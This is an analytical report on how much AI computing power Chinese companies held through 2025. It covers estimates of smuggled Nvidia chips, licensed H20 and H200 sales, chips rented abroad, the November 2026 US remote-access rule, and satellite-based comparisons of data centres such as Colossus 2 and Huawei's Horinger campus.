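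Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long denied that anyone was smuggling the company's most advanced chips into China. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public admission. He said he had learned of the government's interest in Megaspeed in 2024, and that Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of its chips. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

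Huang's admission settles whether smuggling happens, but not how much. His closed-door interview with House investigators two days earlier may not help much either. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times.

### Chips for sale inside China

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. The *Financial Times* found that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips in China over the next three months. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of that. The chip most in demand, and the easiest to find, was the B200, which was then among Nvidia's newest and is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

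Adding this billion to the Supermicro total would probably count some servers twice. The $510 million shipment falls within the same three months, and Supermicro's servers were popular with the dealers. Nobody outside the investigation knows how many of the servers on sale were the ones in the indictment.

Most of the other cases are small. Reporters in 2024 found 70 to 100 sellers, some of whom moved a few dozen chips a month. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them through Thailand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that smugglers have relabelled shipments as tea or toys. The evidence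 is stronger for the small cases than for the large ones. In one small case, a plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China, but that is less than 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimated total.

### How Epoch AI gets from cases to a total

Epoch AI measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed as a given stock of chips. It separately estimates the chips that leave legitimate supply chains (diversion) and the chips that dealers sell in China (resale). Every smuggled chip should go through both steps, so the two totals should agree.

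The diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding known failures. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, so two unresolved cases make up almost 90% of that total.

Epoch AI then discounts the allegations. It assumes that Supermicro's buyer diverted $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China. It keeps about 80% of the total to allow for faulty reporting. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators and journalists have found.

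Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, where authorities catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they catch about 33%. It gives a 90% range of 10 to 80% in its main text, but 10 to 60% in one of its notes. It combines its guesses in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, producing a range of answers.

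A rough version of the sum fits on one line. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the other cases come to about 191,000 H100-equivalents, and the 80% discount brings this down to 153,000. The rest depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling that investigators have found | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
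| 40% | 380,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000 for diversion, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The top and bottom rows of the table differ only in the detection rate, yet they nearly reproduce that interval. The share of Megaspeed's missing chips that went to China has a smaller effect. With the detection rate held at 25%, the total is about 435,000 if none of them did and 790,000 if all of them did.

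The 25% figure may be too low. Once investigators catch a repeat smuggler, they can usually trace earlier shipments, which is why Epoch AI allows for rates as high as 80%. Very large schemes are probably also easier to notice than small ones, and large schemes carry most of the chips. But several months passed between the Commerce Department's inspection of the dummy servers and the Supermicro indictment, so there may be other big cases that prosecutors haven't announced.

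The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can call them. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total, though a few very large dealers would push the total well above that. For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to 20 to 200 dealers and allows for much bigger sellers, like Gate of the Era, during the months of the H20 ban. It then scales the result up because it thinks about 18% of smuggled chips go straight to the companies that use them. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

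Averaging the two simulations, with more weight on diversion, gives the headline estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of this interval is higher than that of either simulation because a low random draw from one is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other, which makes extreme results rarer. This is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but the estimates share some evidence. Five cases appear in both, and the *Financial Times*' $1 billion figure may overlap with the Supermicro case. A total below 290,000 is therefore somewhat more likely than the interval implies.

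At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. The interval runs from about a fifth to more than half. The median estimate for smuggling rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, and the rest of the growth came from smugglers switching to faster chips.

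### Estimates that share their sources

Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model covers two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and cloud companies that act as fronts, buying in bulk and sending part of the hardware to China. As a check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers can advertise the same servers, and some servers can be advertised before the dealer has found them.

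ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its figure for 2024 is CNAS's 140,000 chips, each counted as one H100. For 2025, it ran a similar simulation and got a median of 240,000. After the Supermicro indictment, it raised its lower bound for smuggling, which increased the 2025 median by 30% to 312,000. Another large case could raise Epoch AI's estimate in the same way.

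All three intervals overlap, but this is weaker support than it seems because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of dealers from CNAS, and its range for sales per dealer mostly comes from there too. All three estimates rely on the same few newspaper investigations from 2024. If the reporters talked to unusually busy dealers, or to dealers who exaggerated, all three would be too high.

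### The gap in the Malaysian trade records

Customs records are a more independent check, because they don't depend on anyone spotting a smuggler. Both countries usually record a shipment between them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two sets of records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

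Smuggling could easily produce a gap like this. Someone sending banned servers out of Malaysia has good reason to misdeclare them, while the importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring them correctly. In October 2026 Malaysian officers seized $12.2 million worth of AI servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

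But trade records often differ for innocent reasons. Malaysia may list a server as an export to Singapore or Hong Kong if it stops there on the way, while China lists it as Malaysian because Malaysia is where it was made. Some of the $3.8 billion may also be ordinary servers with no AI chips in them.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap was AI servers at the average price in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through one country. That is more than 60% of the low end of Epoch AI's interval. The figure shouldn't be added to those from the cases because they may overlap, since Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia and Supermicro's buyer was somewhere in the region. But it makes a total much below 200,000 harder to believe.

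Outsiders can trace far fewer chips individually. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched shipping and procurement records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, so its count leaves out any that competent smugglers kept out of the paperwork.

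### How badly the controls leaked

Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval would mean that enforcement had seriously failed. One reason is that the enforcement budget is small compared with what smugglers can make. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, while the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had about $55 million for enforcement.

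The controls still made chips scarce and expensive. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, and one dealer sold about $50 million worth of servers for $103 million. Buyers would not pay that much if they could get enough chips at the normal price. For a company with a good smuggler, though, the price increase was smaller than the threefold rise Aschenbrenner estimated. Even at double the normal price, a smuggled H100 cost slightly less for its speed than the Huawei chip in his example.

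But few companies could get smuggled chips in the quantities that a frontier developer needs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Customs records may miss undeclared chips, but even if they missed every smuggled one, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling would add only about three percentage points to China's share. The controls are only one cause of the difference, since American companies also spend far more on AI and Beijing has discouraged some purchases from Nvidia. Still, the high prices on the grey market suggest that Chinese companies would have bought many more chips if they could.

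Those 660,000 H100-equivalents also represent about as much computing power as xAI, a single American developer, had at the end of 2025. They would have been enough to support a serious competitor if one company had held them all. But many dealers sold them to many buyers, often a few hundred at a time, and Nvidia would not service any that broke down in a large cluster. ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether other engineers can keep them running.

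## Legal sales, rented chips and China's total compute

Chinese companies could use American chips without smuggling them, by buying the weaker ones that US rules allowed and renting the strongest ones in other countries. Export controls changed so often that the cost they added to Chinese compute depended on the month and on which country the chips were in, whereas Aschenbrenner treated that added cost as fairly steady.

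### From the H20 to the H200

Most of the computing power that China bought legally came in Nvidia's cut-down chips for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk, working from Epoch AI's data, counts about 116,000 H800s in the year before the October 2023 rules stopped their sale, and about 1.5 million H20s from then until the licence requirement of April 2025. At roughly $12,000 each, the H20s would have cost nearly $18 billion, but they equal only about 224,000 H100s because an H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100. The H800s provided about half as much computing power as the H20s with less than a tenth as many chips.

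This way of counting understates how useful the H20 is. Its memory is very fast, and according to ChinaTalk the chip is arguably better than an H100 for running models. The H20 therefore gave Chinese companies a lot of capacity for serving users but not much for training.

The licence requirement did not block sales for long. In July 2025 Nvidia said it would sell the H20 in China again, after the government assured it that licences would be granted. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 and matches the H100's full arithmetic speed, with faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*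 (2026), nine months after the government had stopped H20 sales. Officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that they should refuse it.

The new policy, as published in the Federal Register, limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller shipped to American users. It also required the buyer to screen its own customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy is hard to enforce and gives China high-end chips that it would otherwise lack.

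Nvidia's accounts show that it sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Huawei's expected output for 2026 averages about 220,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, so Nvidia's licensed sales that quarter were equivalent to roughly two-fifths of Huawei's expected quarterly output.

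On November 17 Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia between Jensen Huang's resignation and his reinstatement on November 23, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. The US government had permitted these sales, so Nvidia's own decision cut China's supply. Beijing had also been discouraging purchases, and outsiders can't tell how much that contributed.

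### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use Nvidia's best chips without bringing them into China by renting them in Malaysia. A Malaysian cloud company buys the servers and installs them in its own building. The developer sends its code and training data over the internet, trains a model on the servers and downloads the weights.

Until November 2026 this was generally lawful. US rules governed the sale of the servers to the Malaysian company, but not what it did with their computing power. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which Latham & Watkins'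 *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes as a response to this perceived gap. The gap remained in early November, when Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026) reported that one leading Chinese developer was looking for chips in Europe.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips for their own subsidiaries abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. This left it unclear whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence. The Commerce Department did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026, and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the rules.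 Nobody has said how many chips foreign subsidiaries bought in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the department did not tell data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

The developer looking in Europe was Moonshot AI, a Beijing company whose Kimi K3 model attracted much attention in Silicon Valley on its release in July 2026. Within days, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he called this a breach of US export rules. If Moonshot did acquire the servers, his claim about them is well founded, because a Chinese company needs a licence for those anywhere in the world. Ferreira (2026),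 in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, adds that Moonshot would have got round Chinese import controls too. His claim about the chips in Thailand is less clear-cut, because BIS's own opinions suggest that Moonshot broke no rule if it only rented them from an owner who had bought them legally.

Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, though the company disputes them (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 chips, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Moonshot also had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, in an Indonesian data centre. At $4 an hour per chip, $150 million would have rented about 4,300 of them for a year.

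A leading Chinese developer seems to have tried at least four ways of getting American chips, which is good evidence that it wanted them badly. But Kratsios gave no number of chips and only thought it likely that Moonshot had trained on them, so we cannot infer from the accusation how much compute K3 needed or how much of it was abroad.

The total for all Chinese companies is even harder to estimate. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). Its simulation starts from known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia. The largest and least certain is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the American cloud company Oracle. The simulation then adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and scales up the result to allow for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk asked the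 four big American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Even less is known about the smaller cloud companies.

The delay in sending data so far doesn't seem to prevent Chinese developers from using these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk also suggests that it probably does. The chips have to exchange data quickly with one another during training, but they sit in the same building, and a researcher in Beijing can wait an extra fraction of a second to see the results. One of ChinaTalk's readers made a similar objection and proposed a more plausible obstacle, China's legal restrictions on sending users' data abroad.

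### The November 2026 rule

On November 16, the United States released BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that restricts chip rental indirectly, by requiring licences for the chips. It took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Switching existing chips to such customers also requires a licence, even if the chips never move.

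Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, which is low enough to cover any serious training cluster. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run over several linked buildings. Renting a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites would still be legal under this part of the rule. That could work for serving a model to users, but it would be close to useless for training a large one.

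A separate provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Advanced chips now need a licence to go there, except when the buyer is an American company or owned by one and the seller reports the transaction. BIS also made it harder for certain chip designers to persuade a foreign factory that their product is not a restricted AI chip. Huawei had exploited a similar weakness to obtain TSMC's wafers through Sophgo.

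Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. BIS threatens those that carry on without one with "future export restrictions". This threat should worry a cloud company that needs more chips every year more than one that has all the chips it wants and a long contract with a Chinese customer.

There are other reasons to doubt that the rule will cut off all the rented chips:

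- It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a user. ByteDance runs some of the largest of these and also develops frontier models, often on the same kinds of chip. An inspector would have trouble telling which job a cluster was doing last month.
- BIS will consider licences case by case, as it did with the H200, so the government can relax the rule without rewriting it.
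- The main test is what the seller knows. BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but smugglers have already shown that they can set up companies whose owners are hard to trace.

Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The public can comment on the rule until January 19.

The first effects were nevertheless quick. Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. It was unclear whether that halt would outlast the first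 weeks of paperwork. Both decisions affect future supply and left the chips already running in Johor in place.

### Adding up the stock

In the spring of 2026, shortly after the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk published the most complete count of the compute available to Chinese companies. It covers roughly what they had at the end of 2025.

| Source of the chips | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
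|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range for the total, but the ends of that range are the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones. If the errors in the four estimates are unrelated, the range is probably too wide, because all four would have to be far off in the same direction for the total to reach either end. However, the estimates for smuggled and rented chips rest on guesses about undetected activity, and those guesses could easily be further off than their ranges suggest.

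ChinaTalk's count looks higher than others mainly because it includes rented chips. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, leaves them out because they are in other countries. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million it takes as the world total, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. With them, the share is 14%. Which share to use depends on the question, because a Chinese company can train a model on a rented chip in Johor, but Beijing can't seize that chip in a crisis and its owner can cut off access.

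A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million, if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit.

The day after its first count, ChinaTalk published a second by a different author, who estimated the number of chips from the work that Chinese AI systems do. He estimated that serving all users takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents running non-stop. He also estimated that these chips are busy about 55% of the time, which implies 431,000 installed. For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, added half for suspected underreporting, and scaled up to cover other developers and experiments. The result was 298 million chip-hours a year, or about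 128,000 chips running for four months. Serving and training together come to roughly 558,000 chips.

He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any given moment, and divided by that share to get a total of 2.8 million. The two authors had not shared their numbers, and ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that it was on the right track.

The match is much weaker evidence than it looks. The 558,000 already includes idle chips because of the earlier division by 55%, so dividing it again by the 20% of chips that are active counts much of the same idle time twice. Applying the 20% only to the chips that are running (237,000 for users and an average of about 34,000 for training) gives a total of about 1.4 million. Even with the author's method, changing the 20% to 10% or 30% moves the result to 5.6 or 1.9 million. The exercise does support a minimum of roughly half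 a million, which nobody disputes.

The first count is therefore the better guide, and the split between its four sources is more informative than the total. About two-thirds of the computing power comes from foreign-made chips. Chinese-made chips provide the other third, or 904,000 H100-equivalents, but they also relied on foreign parts. Huawei supplied about 700,000 of those H100-equivalents, using foreign memory and, in many cases, dies from TSMC.

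Up to the end of 2025, China's access to compute depended at least as much on US policy and the owners of foreign data centres as on Chinese factories. Aschenbrenner's threefold surcharge doesn't capture this dependence, because a determined state can simply pay a surcharge. If the November rule ended every rental, Chinese developers would lose about a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei was expected to make in all of 2026. They will probably lose much less because of the exemptions and licences. Washington could also increase China's compute, since a full year of H200 sales at the pace of the October quarter would add 320,000 to 380,000 H100-equivalents.

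## Data centres and electricity

Aschenbrenner thought China was strongest in construction, and above all in electricity. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the largest training cluster would have about one million H100-equivalents and need about one gigawatt (GW) of power around 2026, rising to 10 million and 10 GW around 2028, and 100 million and 100 GW around 2030. He thought a buyer might wait a year for the chips but much longer for power, land and permits.

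His figures for 2026 were almost exactly right. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, the site had computing power equivalent to 1.11 million H100 chips and 946 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers by June. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, very close to the growth rate he assumed.

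His claim that China could outbuild the United States has held up less well. China adds electricity much faster, but Chinese clusters run short of chips before they run short of power.

### New power plants in China and the United States

China had 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, up 16.1% in a year, according to official data in Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026). The United States added 53 GW in 2025, and developers plan a record 86 GW for 2026, according to the Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). China's increase of about 540 GW was roughly ten times the American increase in 2025, although the American figures cover only large installations and include batteries, which store electricity without generating any.

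Most of the generating capacity China added in 2025 can't run a data centre around the clock. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) also reports 119 GW of new wind, so solar and wind together made up about four-fifths of the increase. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that wind and solar were 47.3% of all Chinese capacity at the end of the year but supplied only 22% of the electricity.

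China's lead is no smaller if we count only plants that can run at any hour. Its thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew by 6% to just over 1,500 GW, an increase of about 85 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). In the United States, solar, batteries and wind make up 93% of the capacity planned for 2026, leaving about 6 GW for everything else.

### Sizing a data centre from above

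Few companies publish how many chips they have at each site, so researchers estimate the number from the buildings, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites need rows of fans outside or on the roof, which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI uses the type of cooling unit and the number and width of its fans to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. It multiplies this by the number of units and subtracts an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the site's IT power, the electricity available to its computers.

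Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at a Google site in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit for the site implies almost the same capacity. American permits can also list backup generators and gas turbines. For sites in China, Epoch AI relies more on company statements and local government notices.

Epoch AI then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network power. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened. The type matters because a building full of Nvidia's latest chips has more than twice the computing power of one that uses the same electricity for Ascends.

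Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors can be larger if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They left out one of its three zones because the buildings there had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus had dense cooling, with a combined capacity of 286 MW. Three of the four were running. The evidence was coloured ghosting from moving fans in some images and what seemed to be water vapour rising from a tower in another.

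Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that 76% of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone, which would put 170 MW in use. Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2. Their 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3 to 13% of Colossus 2. The estimate was 89,000 until a revision on November 6, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

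Horinger is probably not China's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, at 123,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 388,000 in late 2027. But that projection is based on the construction of the buildings, and filling them would take about 510,000 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei had sold 907,000 in total by March 2026, and the foreign memory it needs to make more is running out.

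The American site may also have grown since Epoch AI's estimate. *馬斯克xAI算力狂飆的戰略意圖與全球AI晶片競賽變局* (張, 2026) reports that Musk said in September that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips and could have 1.21 million by the end of December. If it reached that number, Horinger's share would fall to about 3%. But that many chips would need more than 2.5 GW, and Epoch AI expects the site to have 1.5 GW in early 2027. Musk's earlier figures for the site also exceeded what had been built. When he was claiming 1 GW, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested 350 MW of cooling.

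### Power, efficiency and chips

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger because it has 5.6 times as much electricity and gets 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt.

The second factor comes from the chips, and is easiest to see by comparing different chips running on the same 100 MW. SpaceX's stock-market filing gives 220 MW for 110,000 Nvidia GB300s and their servers. Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other equipment, for a total of about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. The Ascend figures in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates for the two Chinese sites.

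| Chips in a 100 MW data centre | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300, as at Colossus 2 | 44,000 | 111,000 |
| Ascend 910C, as at VNET's site | 73,000 | 56,000 |
| Ascend 910C with a few 910Bs, as at Horinger | 66,000 | 48,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, as projected for a new building at Horinger | 56,000 | 27,000 |

With Ascend 910Cs, the Chinese operator gets about half as much peak computing power from the same electricity. The newer 950DT delivers even less, although the value in the table's last row is uncertain. That value would rise to about 36,000 if Epoch AI's power figure for that building includes the racks Epoch expects to stay empty. The table also leaves out memory speed, which matters more for the 950DT's intended work. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation.

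China has enough electricity to make up for less efficient hardware by using more power. At Horinger's efficiency, Huawei would need about 2.3 GW to match Colossus 2, which is less than half a percent of the generating capacity China added in 2025. SemiAnalysis describes the same trade-off in Huawei's 384-chip system, which outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip rack although each Huawei chip is a third as fast.

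The larger factor, the 5.6-fold difference in electricity, more likely reflects a shortage of chips than a shortage of power. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.46 million Ascend 910Cs, 60% more than Huawei had sold to all its customers by March 2026. Cottier and Bye calculate that the Horinger campus, at its actual size, had used 11% of all the 910Cs sold.

Part of the gap also comes from Huawei spreading its chips among many customers and sites. If all 907,000 of those 910Cs were in one place, they would form a cluster equal to about 690,000 H100s, or 62% of Colossus 2. China could easily power it, but the United States has several sites of this class. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle as having more power than Colossus 2, and OpenAI's site in Abilene as having slightly less.

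### DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 Ascends

A reported DeepSeek project in Inner Mongolia fits the same pattern. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a roughly 1 GW site at Ulanqab that could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports a planned order of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and The Next Web notes that DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan.

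The best version of the 950DT performs 1,034 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Lockwood, a reference page on the Ascend line. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion. The 160,000 chips would therefore equal about 84,000 H100s, slightly more than Horinger has now. Huawei also sells versions with fewer working cores. If DeepSeek got only the weakest version, and speed fell in proportion to the number of cores, the chips would equal about 65,000 H100s.

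If each chip draws as much power as Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies, this order would use 220 to 290 MW, less than a third of the planned gigawatt. TechNode reports that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. DeepSeek plans to use the chips to run its models for users and currently has no plans to train on them, so the site would do little to help it build a larger model.

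### Turbines and lawsuits in Memphis

Electricity is a more serious problem for American developers, because they can get the chips. Colossus 2 still grew quickly. Workers began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025, and the first chips were running by October on 239 MW. Eight months later the site had four times as much power. At Horinger, the first AI building opened 20 months after land clearing began, and at VNET's site this took about 15 months. At these two sites, China's speed at building power plants has not made data centres quicker to open, though a company that is short of chips has less reason to hurry.

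SpaceX's AI division, xAI, got its power quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen the location to get approval sooner. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI was running the turbines without permits. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that the groups believed there were 33 turbines, that the state regulator confirmed 46, and that satellite images from mid-May showed 59. The NAACP then sought an emergency injunction to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

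Local opponents could therefore threaten an American cluster that already has its chips. Aschenbrenner had expected such obstacles and called the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made". He argued that natural gas could power even the 100 GW cluster, with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants that would each take around two years to build.

Aschenbrenner's forecast about gas has held up better than his two-year timeline. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with seeing early that power would be a constraint, but reports that waiting times for large turbines have reached six years. A developer who ordered turbines in 2026 would get them in 2032, after his date for the trillion-dollar cluster. Smaller mobile turbines like those xAI installed avoid the wait, but it is hard to imagine using them at a hundred times the scale.

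### Clusters that do not exist yet

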